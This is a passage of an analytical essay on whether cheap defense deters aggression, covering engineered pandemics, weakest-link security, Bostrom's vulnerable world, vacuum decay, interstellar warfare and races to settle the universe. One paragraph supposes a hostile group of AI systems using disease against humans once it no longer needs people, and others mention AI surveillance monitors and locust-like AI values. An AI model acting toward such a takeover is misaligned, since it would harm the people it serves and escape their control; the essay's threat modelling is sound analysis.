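A pathogen kills people without giving the attacker control of anything, and it may spread back to the attacker's own population. Esvelt thinks pathogens are of little use to powerful states because they spread slowly and can't be aimed. The Soviet Union still ran a large biological weapons program, but there is little sign that such programs have helped states gain territory or wealth. Engineered disease therefore gives aggressive values no steady selective advantage.

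This is little comfort when the attacker wants mass death. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members included a trained virologist, began a biological weapons program in 1990. The program brought the cult no lasting power, and police arrested the virologist in 1995. Selection works against such groups, but new ones can always form, and one success could be catastrophic. This danger is central to Bostrom's idea of a vulnerable world.

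The exception is an attacker whose own population is protected. Disease leaves land, buildings and machines intact, so an attacker who survives it can take them. After Europeans reached the Americas, smallpox and other diseases killed a large share of the inhabitants, while many of the newcomers had acquired immunity in childhood. The Europeans mostly didn't plan these epidemics, but they took much of the land. AI systems can't catch human diseases, so a hostile group of them would have the same advantage once it no longer needed people to run its power stations and factories.

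Better defenses could make an attack more tempting if only one country has them. Suppose a state could gain 30 from a pandemic that weakened its rivals but lose 60 from infections at home, so it has no reason to start one. If clean air and respirators cut its own losses by nine-tenths, to 6, the attack would leave it 24 better off. Giving its rivals the same protection would remove most of the gain, so a country that develops such defenses has a selfish reason to share them.

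## Is one domain without a good defense enough to undo the others?

Impassable borders may be of no use to a country with no protection against a new virus, depending on how safety in separate domains combines. Hirshleifer (1983) analyzed a similar problem in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, where the efforts of separate people combine into something they all share.

### Weakest links, best shots and sums

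Economists had usually assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute, as when each household sends soldiers to a common army. Hirshleifer added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts. If each household on a low island maintains its own stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories develop vaccines and everyone uses the best one.

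The weakest-link rule gives people less reason to leave the work to others. A household that neglects its stretch of the wall floods its own house, while a laboratory that does nothing can still use another's vaccine. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern in experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

All three rules describe some part of security. Allied armies roughly add up, and so do layers of defense if an attacker has to get through every one. But if an attacker needs only one of several routes, security depends on the weakest link. Hirshleifer's encouraging result is less helpful in that case, because it assumes that everyone wants the wall to hold, and someone who wants a flood will leave a gap on purpose.

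### The cheapest route

Suppose a country spends 10 on defense in each of three domains.

| Domain | k | Cost of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Borders | 10 | 100 |
| Disease | 8 | 80 |
| Computers | 0.5 | 5 |

If breaking into the computers is enough to take control of the country, the attacker spends 5 and ignores the other routes. The effective ratio is 0.5, and more spending on the borders would be wasted.

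The country could move money to its computers, but that doesn't solve the problem. To make every route cost an attacker 100, it would have to spend 10 on borders, 12.5 on disease and 200 on computers, or 222.5 in total. In general, when each domain needs its own defense and any of them yields control, the combined ratio K is given by

1/K = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + 1/k₃

Here K is about 0.45, slightly lower than the k of the worst domain. K can also be low when every domain has a good defense, since ten domains that each have a k of 10 give a K of only 1. A defense that covers several routes at once would raise K.

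But if an attack on the computers can only do damage, an attacker who wants to take over the country must use one of the other routes, and the cheaper one costs 80. The strong domains still protect the country from takeover, though not from sabotage and extortion.

Many real cases lie between these two. Suppose an intruder can't govern the country through its computers but can switch off its border defenses for a day, which lowers k at the border from 10 to 2. Conquest then takes 5 for the intrusion and 20 for the invasion, for a total of 25 instead of 100.

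### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if a future invention made mass destruction easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a history in which a piece of glass, some metal and a battery would have been enough to make one.

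Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and the world can't reliably solve its most important coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

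Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing a little harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
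| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Type 1 is the hardest case for the argument about cheap defense. Cheap defense makes aggression unprofitable, but members of the apocalyptic residual aren't looking for profit. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether a disaster would require one such person or thousands.

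Bostrom concludes that either extremely effective preventive policing or strong global governance could be enough for some vulnerabilities, but that a general solution would require both. To illustrate the policing, he imagines a world in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. If this cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help despots and doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. But he warns against waiting for a clear threat, because the system would take years to build and the threat might leave only days to respond.

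The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson had not seen any data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage over time. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. This is a good reason to doubt that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence against a single invention that changes everything at once. Hanson also objected that policies designed for extreme cases tend to be bad, and that strong government has its own extreme dangers, which Bostrom mostly sets aside.

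Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping possible technologies so that people can identify the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. It also argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilization. Its main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is thin evidence, but the concern is reasonable. Surveillance that made ten times as many people want to attack would double the number of successful attacks if it stopped 80 percent of attempts, but would cut the number by 90 percent if it stopped 99 percent.

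### A small chance for each of many actors

When many actors can each cause a disaster alone, a tiny chance for each one can add up to a large chance overall. If each of N actors independently has a probability p of doing it, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose p is one in a million per century.

| Number of actors | Chance of a disaster within a century |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 percent |
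| 100,000 | 10 percent |
| 1 million | 63 percent |
| 10 million | 99.995 percent |

The calculation assumes that the actors decide independently. If a million AI systems were exact copies that always made the same choice, the chance of disaster would be only one in a million. Identical software made the robot garrisons more vulnerable, but here it would mean fewer independent chances for disaster.

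Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, applies this reasoning to space and argues that interstellar settlement will probably end in a disaster that destroys a galactic civilization. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the underlying point that spreading out protects people from local disasters but creates more places where an unstoppable one could start. A civilization with 100 billion settled star systems would face as much of that risk every century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries.

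The two effects oppose each other. Suppose that in each century, each settlement has a 10 percent chance of dying out from a local cause and a 0.1 percent chance of starting a disaster that kills everyone everywhere.

| Settlements | Chance that nobody survives the century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 percent |
| 3 | 0.4 percent |
| 10 | 1 percent |
| 100 | 9.5 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent |

In this example three settlements are much safer than one, but a thousand are much more dangerous.

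### Could anyone destroy the universe?

Vacuum decay is the clearest candidate for an unstoppable disaster. In physics, a vacuum is the lowest-energy state available to the fields that fill space. Ours may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If a large enough bubble of the lower-energy state formed anywhere, it would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, and any warning would arrive only just before it. Smaller bubbles would collapse, because making their surface takes more energy than their volume releases.

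Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, contacted 105 physicists and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6 percent chance that our vacuum is metastable. They then estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger its decay if it is. Eleven of the 20 answered zero and five gave at least 90 percent, and this wide disagreement is more informative than the average. The paper reports an average of 18.8 percent, which can't be right if those counts are correct, because five answers of at least 90 percent would bring the average to at least 22.5 percent.

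Some of those who answered zero argued that the hot early universe and countless violent events since have already tested this. Those at the other extreme argued that a sufficiently advanced civilization can do anything the laws of physics allow.

*Destroying the universe*, a 2026 analysis of the physics, finds that the evidence from cosmic rays may not rule out every way of triggering decay. Cosmic rays have struck Earth with about 50 times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider, which is strong evidence that the next few generations of colliders are safe. But these were mostly collisions between two particles. Triggering decay through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, would probably require many Higgs particles in a precise arrangement, which nature may never have produced. This would take less energy than lifting a 100-kilogram weight about a meter, but the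 analysis finds no realistic way to create the arrangement.

The analysis puts the chance that a very advanced civilization could trigger vacuum decay at about 25 percent, combining a 10 percent chance through the Higgs field with a 16 percent chance through less understood effects of quantum gravity. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who expected space to be defense-dominant put the chance at around 40 percent, citing the best-informed people they had heard from. All these figures are guesses about physics that nobody can yet test.

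If vacuum decay is possible and requires only a star's resources, billions of actors could eventually be able to cause it, and even a tiny chance of each one doing so would add up. If it takes the resources of a whole galaxy, far fewer actors could cause it, and they could watch one another more easily.

### Living with one bad domain

A country can sometimes make up for a weak defense in one domain by threatening to retaliate in another. For example, a country with poor computer security and a strong army can threaten to punish sabotage with force. If a rival would gain 20 from the sabotage and lose 30 from the punishment, the threat works only if the rival expects to be identified and punished at least two-thirds of the time. Threats of retaliation don't deter attackers who are willing to die.

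Distance helps against dangers that weaken or slow down as they spread. It may also leave people with less to fight about. *Space settlement and the time of perils* gives the example of Bolivia and Bhutan, which don't go to war, presumably because they have so little to do with each other. Distance is much less help against vacuum decay. In a model from *Destroying the universe*, settlers at the outer edge can escape if they expand fast enough to stay ahead of the bubbles of decay. If the bubbles are faster, they destroy almost everything.

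Backups can turn a catastrophe into a setback. A town that can run its waterworks by hand loses less when an intruder shuts down the computers, and a country with several years of stored food could survive the loss of its crops. But backups are useless if the same disaster destroys all of them.

If none of these is enough, the remaining option is central control of only the domain that lacks a good defense. Bostrom suggests this for biology, for example by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Such control is much narrower than a world government, and a community under it could still keep its own laws, religion and economy. But Bostrom warns that it would cover only some dangers and might not last.

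Narrow control still has to reach everyone, and defense-dominant technology makes that harder. With k at 10, a community that spends 10 on defense can keep out anyone with less than 100 to spend, including inspectors as well as conquerors. An enforcer with 2,000 could get in, but it could also overpower any peaceful community that spends less than 200 on defense. The hope was that gentle communities could be safe without anyone having that much power over them.

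Communities might avoid this dilemma by agreeing to inspections before they become able to refuse them. Some of Stone's readers suggested sending AI monitors with the first settlers to each star. Stone thinks a system that prevented all such disasters would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, observe every dangerous activity and be impossible to overthrow. He admits that this sounds authoritarian. Bostrom suggests reducing the risk of abuse by requiring several independent parties to approve any use of a surveillance system, and by having it reveal only the information needed. That could help, but someone would still have to decide which activities are too dangerous to allow, and no community could opt out of the decision.

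## Would war between stars and galaxies favor the defender?

Settlers around distant stars could refuse inspectors only if they could also hold off armies, which depends mainly on distance. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Beren Millidge (2025), an AI researcher who admits to not being a physicist, imagines a war between two equal civilizations, one in the Milky Way and the other in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. Each uses the energy of its whole galaxy and has every useful technology that known physics allows. Millidge concludes that the attacker would have to spend far more than the defender. The essay doesn't calculate an overall k, so the conclusion depends on how each weapon compares with the defense against it.

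### Lasers

The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser powered by Dyson spheres, which are swarms of collectors that capture most of a star's light. Millidge supposes that the spheres could together focus 10³⁵ watts on a spot a few hundred kilometers across. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would need about a millisecond, not the 10 microseconds Millidge mistakenly gives. The victims would get no warning, because no signal can outrun light.

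But the attacker sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit after 5 million years, but a habitat with engines can change course. If it changes its velocity by one kilometer per second in a random direction just after the light the attacker sees has left it, it will be about 17 light-years from its expected position when the beam arrives. If the attacker spread all 10³⁵ watts over a circle of that radius, the light would be about a thousandth as strong as sunlight on Earth.

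Millidge also underestimates how large the laser must be. Light spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is roughly

r = 1.22 × λL/D

where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the aperture, the width of the surface that sends out the light. Millidge suggests apertures thousands of kilometers across. With a wavelength of one micrometer, a 1,000-kilometer aperture would make a spot about 3 × 10¹⁰ meters in radius, or 30 million kilometers. A 300-kilometer spot needs an aperture of nearly 10¹¹ meters, about two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An anonymous online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, noticed the problem but overcorrected. It gives an aperture of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ meters, at least a thousand times too large by its own formula.

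An aperture of 10¹¹ meters is about as wide as a structure built around a star, so a civilization that builds Dyson spheres might be able to make one. The emitters would have to fill most of that width, because a sparse array sends most of its light outside the spot, and their light waves would have to stay in step across the whole structure. A smaller laser could still destroy a planet. Even spread over 30 million kilometers, 10³⁵ watts would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about six hours.

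The correction therefore does little for people on planets, but it helps defenders who shoot at nearby targets. With the same 1,000-kilometer aperture, a defender firing at a target one light-hour away would make a spot just over a meter in radius.

### Projectiles and invasion fleets

The attacker could also launch solid projectiles at close to the speed of light. Unlike a beam, a projectile can carry sensors and steer toward a moving habitat, but the defender has time to react because light from the launch arrives first. At 90% of light speed, the projectile arrives about 280,000 years after that light, which Millidge rounds to 250,000. At 99%, the warning time is about 25,000 years.

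A defender who misses the launch has much less time, because the projectile follows close behind its own light. If the first light the defender sees left the projectile when it was ten light-hours away, the projectile arrives just over an hour after that light. Millidge would therefore put sensors far outside the galaxy, and perhaps clouds of dust that would damage projectiles and make them glow. Attackers could keep their projectiles cold and dark, but Millidge thinks the defender would probably have the advantage in the search, since little else in intergalactic space is so large and fast.

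The defender only has to make a projectile miss, not destroy it. A projectile with a mass of a billion kilograms, traveling at 0.9 of light speed, has about 10²⁶ joules of kinetic energy. Pushing it sideways by 28 meters per second an hour before impact would make it miss by 100 kilometers. Lasers could do this with about 2 × 10¹⁹ joules even if they used only the pressure of light, which is an inefficient way to push. That is millions of times less energy than the attacker needed to accelerate the projectile, though the defender must also disable its steering so that it can't correct its course.

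This comparison exaggerates the defender's overall advantage. Millidge thinks an attacker could launch trillions of projectiles and time them to arrive together, while one defensive installation might handle hundreds or thousands a second. At a thousand a second, the installation would need more than 30 years to deal with a trillion. As on Garfinkel and Dafoe's ten-point front, the attacker can choose where to concentrate its attack, so the defender needs many installations that cover one another.

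An attacker needs an invasion fleet to take control of anything, because lasers and projectiles can't do that. The fleet has to slow down when it arrives. Lasers at home can push the ships up to speed, but the ships may have to carry their own fuel for braking. If their engines expel exhaust at a tenth of light speed, a fleet moving at 0.9 of light speed must start braking with about 2.5 million tons of ships and fuel for every ton that arrives. Even a perfect engine that emitted only light would need 4.4 tons.

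The exhaust would also point at the defenders, perhaps for thousands of years. Ships could instead brake with magnetic sails, which drag against the thin gas in space, but Millidge expects the drag to give off visible radiation too. On arrival, the invaders would face an established industry while their own supplies were millions of years away. Millidge thinks they would do better to wait until bombardment had damaged the defenses, then send small probes to replicate in the wreckage. The defenders would have to find nearly all of the probes, since a single missed one could eventually build lasers inside the galaxy.

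Distance therefore protects a civilization better against conquest than against destruction. It also makes threats awkward, because the attacker would have to wait 5 million years for a reply to its demands.

### The price of being hard to hit

Millidge compares attacking a dispersed defender to punching holes in fog. The defender takes the hydrogen out of its stars and distributes it among billions of habitats that move at random. It also keeps hidden factories in reserve and prepares to retaliate.

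Scattering for defense could sacrifice much of a civilization's output even if each attack is easy to stop. Parts of a mind that are light-years apart take years to exchange a signal, so a scattered civilization may have to give up its fastest and most powerful minds. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who expected space to be defense-dominant called a similar problem a major counterargument. The most efficient giant structures may also be easy targets because they can't dodge quickly enough. If living in scattered habitats cut a galaxy's output by 40 percent, the defender would lose 40 of its 100 before it built any sensors.

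A civilization can't wait for an enemy to appear before scattering, because the first laser strike comes without warning. In peacetime, compact civilizations could outgrow scattered ones, just as communities that neglect their walls can outgrow fortified neighbors.

### Unequal rivals and unknown physics

The assumption that both sides are equal also helps the defender. If an attacker is willing to spend the output of 1,000 galaxies to take one, that galaxy can survive only if k is above 1,000.

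A young civilization may have no defense. Humanity lives on one planet whose orbit an enemy could predict far in advance, so Millidge recommends moving some people into free-moving habitats. In a 2026 video about Millidge's essay, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says people could almost certainly do this within 1,000 years. Wiblin thinks an attack before then is unlikely because nobody has destroyed the Earth in the past billion years. That is some evidence against hostile neighbors, but weaker than it looks, since we would not be here if an attack had succeeded.

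Millidge rules out wormholes and travel faster than light. An invader who could bring one end of a working wormhole could send an army through it and would no longer need a long supply line. Defenders could also use wormholes to move reinforcements, so it isn't clear which side they would favor, but a conclusion about civilizations with billions of years of further science should allow for surprises.

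The essay also sets aside cyberattacks, where Millidge expects defenders to have the advantage because cryptography has favored them. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are a reason to be less confident of this. Scattering habitats across a galaxy wouldn't protect them if they all ran the same vulnerable software.

### Wars over shorter distances

Millidge accepts that the defender's advantage shrinks between neighboring stars. The table shows why, assuming that a habitat secretly changes its speed by one kilometer per second and the attacker's projectiles travel at 90% of the speed of light.

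| Distance | Age of targeting information when a laser hits | How far the habitat could have strayed | Warning if the defender sees a projectile's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 light-minutes | 40 minutes | 2,400 kilometers | 2 minutes |
| 4 light-years | 8 years | 250 million kilometers | 5 months |
| 50,000 light-years | 100,000 years | 0.3 light-years | 5,600 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 17 light-years | 280,000 years |

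Suppose a billion joules per square meter is enough to wreck a habitat. A laser with the full output of a star like the Sun could sweep a region 250 million kilometers in radius in about six days. Sweeping the whole face of the Milky Way with 10³⁵ watts would take about 220 million years.

In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg concludes that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. Settlers who spread through the solar system might at first be too far apart to fight easily, until better travel brought them within reach. At the largest scales, the expansion of the universe carries regions apart so fast that no weapon could cross between them. Sandberg also gives an example of an attack that isn't for gain, in which a civilization that cared only about preventing suffering might attack a neighbor whose way of life caused pain.

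Gwern's essay *Colder Wars* argues that interstellar war would strongly favor whoever strikes first. The targets would be planets, which can't dodge, and the weapons would be asteroids or small moons. An attacker could push an object out of the victim's own Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, leaving the victim unsure whom to punish. This would weaken deterrence by retaliation, though an attacker who wanted the planet would have to reveal itself to take possession.

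*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* argues the opposite about asteroids: aiming one at a planet is harder than deflecting it, because the attacker needs a path that hits and almost any other path will do for the defender. Gwern anticipates this argument and says that an asteroid could carry lasers to fight off attempts to deflect it, but concedes that it isn't clear which side would win. Gwern and Millidge mostly agree about planets, since Millidge argues that defenders would be safer largely because they would no longer live on them.

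### Earth orbit

Military writers are concerned with war on a much smaller scale. The Council on Geostrategy's *Embracing orbital warfare* argues that orbital warfare, the use of spacecraft to control space by maneuver or attack, has already begun. Countries use satellites to spy, threaten and gain better positions without fighting openly. In CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, a speaker said nearly every country under discussion had some electronic warfare capability, but fewer had more escalatory weapons.

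Goodman, a US Space Force officer, argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) that attackers are gaining an advantage in orbit, partly because satellites have become easier to track. Goodman uses "offense dominance" in Van Evera's loose sense, that attack is easier than usual. In 2008 the United States destroyed one of its own satellites, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with a missile strike that cost $40 million to $60 million. Goodman conservatively estimates the ratio of the strike's cost to the satellite's value at 1 to 4.

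That ratio compares the cost of the attack with the value of the target, so it is not k, which would compare the cost of the attack with what the owner spent on protection. It shows that destroying an unprotected satellite can cost much less than the satellite is worth, but not how well protection would work. Goodman's other example has the same problem. Researchers jammed a drone's GPS receiver at close range with a $420 radio, while the 24 satellites that GPS needs would cost about $11.9 billion. But jamming blocks the signal only in one area and leaves the satellites unharmed.

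Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, also argues that attackers have the advantage, because space is transparent and remote. Defenders there can't rely on concealment, fortified positions or nearby supply bases, so Kleitz recommends counterattacking immediately. In Millidge's scenario, defenders have hiding places and local industry, which explains much of the disagreement with Kleitz.

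Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance toward defense. If a replacement satellite costs $1 million and a missile costs $10 million, shooting satellites down one at a time is a losing strategy. Goodman objects that such networks can't do every military job. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many satellites at once, though it would also harm other countries' satellites.

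### Who would hold the galaxies?

Wiblin expects that, if Millidge is right about the largest distances, each galaxy will remain with whoever settled it first. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would get more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading another. Millidge allows for short wars early on, when rival settlers reach the same galaxy at about the same time. This stability also depends on each galaxy remaining united or having good internal defenses, because a civil war would be fought over shorter distances, where attackers do better.

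The commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80 percent chance that space is defense-dominant in most respects, because resources there are far away and hard to reach quickly, which favors whoever is already there. The commenter made exceptions for vacuum decay and other destructive chain reactions, such as setting off supernovas. Based on the 80 percent figure, the commenter estimated that leaving locust-like rivals unchecked might lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value.

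These are one person's guesses. The step from 80 percent to 20 percent assumes that locust-like rivals take everything if defense is weak and nothing if it is strong. If these rivals settled a tenth of the galaxies before anyone else arrived, strong defenses would let them keep those galaxies, and the expected loss would be 28 percent.

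## Does defense help against rivals who simply grow faster and arrive first?

Rivals that expand as fast as they can could end up with most of the universe without attacking anybody. In *The Great Filter*, Robin Hanson points out that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to reproduce become outnumbered by others.

Growth alone can have this effect within a single solar system. Suppose two groups build solar collectors around the Sun, each doubling its stock every year, and one starts four years before the other. The first group always has 16 times as many collectors. When the two have captured all the sunlight, the first group holds 94 percent of it, and raising k would not change that share.

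### Hanson's model of settlement

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who spread from star to star. A colony grows at one star, then spends its resources on "seeds", ships that can found new colonies. It chooses how long to grow before launching, how far and fast the seeds fly, and how well to protect them against dust and radiation. The first seed to land at a star gets it, and the model includes no fighting over occupied stars.

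Let R be the resources available for seeds, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the trip. The average number of survivors is

G = R/(C × A)

If G, the average number of surviving seeds per colony, is above 1 at the front, some colonists can give up part of that surplus for speed by launching sooner or sending their seeds farther. They pull ahead, and their descendants become the new front. The process stops only when G at the front falls to 1.

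For example, a colony that can build 1,000 seeds might send them on short trips that 100 survive, or on trips so long and fast that only one survives. A cautious colony that chooses the short trips has far more descendants at first, but by the time they move outward, a reckless colony's descendants have already taken the stars ahead.

Colonies at the front therefore put nearly everything they grow into ships that never arrive. Hanson calculates that if the danger per light-year is constant, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth only as much as a million that are twice as penetrating. A colony would devote up to a million times as many resources to each tougher seed. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' values hurry after the front instead of building lasting societies, and they ignore resources that can't support rapid growth.

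Those leftovers could support a slower group with different values. A second wave traveling at 79 percent of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume, because 0.79³ is 0.49. Hanson mentions such slower waves but doesn't model them. Slower waves would do poorly if the first settlers left defenses that kept others away from unused stars.

Selection needs many generations to have this much effect, and *Space races* questions whether there would be enough. Hanson's settlers travel short distances and reproduce often. In the plan that *Relativistic Colonization* discusses, one solar system sends a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe sends copies of itself to every star there. This takes only about two generations. If faster settlers have 1 percent more descendants per generation, their numbers relative to everyone else grow by 2 percent in two generations,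 but about 20,000-fold in a thousand.

### Cane toads

Biologists have observed selection for speed in an animal invasion. In 1935 Australian researchers released cane toads in Queensland to eat beetles that damaged sugarcane. Ben Phillips and colleagues reported in 2006 that the toads had spread at about 10 kilometers a year from the 1940s to the 1960s, but by then were advancing at more than 50. Toads with longer legs moved faster and arrived first in new areas, and toads at the front had longer legs than those in long-established populations.

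A toad can benefit from speed without harming its rivals. Only fast toads reach the front, so they breed with one another, and some of their offspring are faster still. Climate and terrain may explain part of the acceleration, but a later breeding experiment suggested that some of it was genetic. Toads whose parents came from the front dispersed faster than those whose parents came from long-settled areas.

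Behind the front, the toads slowed down. Tom Lindström and colleagues (2013) used eight years of radio-tracking data from one site to estimate that the first arrivals would travel more than twice as far in a year as toads that lived there a few years later. This supports Hanson's account of the front but not the prediction that those left behind keep hurrying. But unlike toads, Hanson's colonists can plan for the distant future.

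### Starting together or far apart

How much a small difference in speed matters depends on where the rivals start. Suppose two groups leave the same solar system, one at 0.98 of the speed of light and the other, a year later, at 0.99. The second catches up after 98 years of travel, at a distance of

(0.99 × 0.98)/(0.99 − 0.98) ≈ 97 light-years

If each group claims every star it reaches first, the slower group gets roughly 15,000 of the Milky Way's more than 100 billion stars. The faster group can take the rest, along with every other galaxy within reach.

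Civilizations that start far apart mostly expand into different regions. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, assume that expanding civilizations stop when they meet. If two civilizations leave their homes at the same time, at 0.99 and 0.98 of light speed, they meet 0.99/(0.99 + 0.98), or 50.25 percent, of the way from the faster one's home to the slower one's. The faster civilization gets only a quarter of a percent of that distance past the midpoint.

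The table compares these cases and adds the effect of leaving late. It ignores the expansion of the universe.

| A group's disadvantage | Rival from the same home | Rival from a billion light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| Travels at 0.98 of light speed instead of 0.99, but leaves a year earlier | Keeps only the first 97 light-years | Border is 2.5 million light-years closer to the group's home |
| Same speed, but leaves a year later | Gets nothing | Border is half a light-year closer |
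| Same speed, but leaves a million years later | Gets nothing | Border is half a million light-years closer |

Selection for speed is therefore strong within a civilization and weak between distant ones. A civilization could spend a million years deciding what to do with its galaxies and lose very little to distant aliens, but members of that civilization who refused to wait could take all of them in the meantime.

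In unlimited space, the faster of two separate civilizations would eventually surround the slower one. If they expanded at 0.99 and 0.98 times the speed of light, the slower civilization would be confined to a ball whose radius is about 49 times the distance between their homes. For homes ten light-years apart, the radius would be only about 490 light-years. For homes a billion light-years apart, it would be about 49 billion light-years, which is farther than any ship can travel in an expanding universe.

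### Which values would win the race?

Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) generalizes Hanson's idea. Some values encourage expansion more than others, so the civilizations and AI systems that control the most resources will tend to have those values. Buhler also expects selection to be much stronger within civilizations than between them, unless one set of values becomes permanently dominant early on.

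Buhler calls the thesis trivially true but is uncertain how much it matters. A commenter on the essay doubted that either kind of selection would be strong, because the people trying to control advanced AI seem more acquisitive than average but not drastically so. Buhler replied that selection would be stronger once people began racing to settle space, unless AI had already fixed their values.

Carlsmith's locust-like values are the extreme case. A civilization with these values might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. A civilization that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people, or even with paperclips, would have a strong reason not to burn it.

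Physics limits how much speed extra energy can add. Accelerating a ship to 0.99 of light speed takes about 50 percent more energy than accelerating it to 0.98. A ship already traveling at 0.99 can gain only about another 1 percent, however much energy it uses. That gain hardly matters against a distant rival, but it could decide a race between groups that start from the same place.

Rivals who want to use their galaxies can agree to avoid this waste. Suppose two civilizations each burn 40 of every 100 units of resources to keep up with the other. If both stop, the border stays where it was and each has 40 more units to use. But a locust-like civilization wants to burn resources, so it wouldn't regard the 40 saved units as a gain, and the other civilization couldn't offer them as a reason to stop. Carlsmith therefore thinks the best futures would require people to prevent or constrain this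 type of competitor, though he finds the amount of control involved frightening.

Buhler argues that concern about suffering also slows expansion. Settlers who value happiness and don't mind suffering can leave immediately. Those who do mind may first want to know whether the software that runs their ships can suffer, how to avoid wars with other civilizations, and whether someone could later corrupt their values. They may even decide not to go. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) gives about a 70 percent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. It also predicts that the people who keep developing the technology will eventually hold most of the power, and that they will want to settle space simply because those who didn't want to will have dropped out.

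### Expanding first and enjoying later

In 2012, Shulman replied to the worry about locusts by imagining a race between them and "Eudaimonians", who want to create many people with rich, happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as possible until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating those lives. Until then, their probes only need to carry the instruction to do so.

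A probe would already need so much data for navigation and manufacturing that the instruction might add only a billionth to it. Shulman suggests the extra mass might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance events, such as collisions with dust, would matter far more. With a speed difference this small, even civilizations that started ten light-years apart would divide the reachable universe almost equally.

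The Eudaimonians would have to burn some galaxies to keep up. But as they neared the limit of the reachable universe, there would be less left to race for, and so less reason to burn anything. About half the volume of a sphere lies in the outermost fifth of its radius, so even if they burned everything they reached in the first four-fifths of the journey, they could still have about half of their galaxies left to enjoy.

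Hanson agreed that patient settlers could do this but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Digital probes can also compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their values should change much less over many generations than those of living things.

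Christiano argued in 2013 that selection among good planners favors only patience, which extends this reply beyond space. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that altruism might survive for this reason, but expects it to remain a minority value. Much of today's altruism comes from emotions that competition could remove. Selfish people could also become as patient as altruists if they expected to live for billions of years. And Tomasik doubts that caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace corporations and rich people who plan well over shorter periods. By default, he expects altruists to have about as much influence in the distant future as they have among powerful people today.

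These doubts don't show that altruists would lose the race. If altruists launch 10 percent of the ships, and their ships are as fast as everyone else's, they should end up with about 10 percent of the galaxies. Shulman's strategy would let them keep their share but wouldn't increase it.

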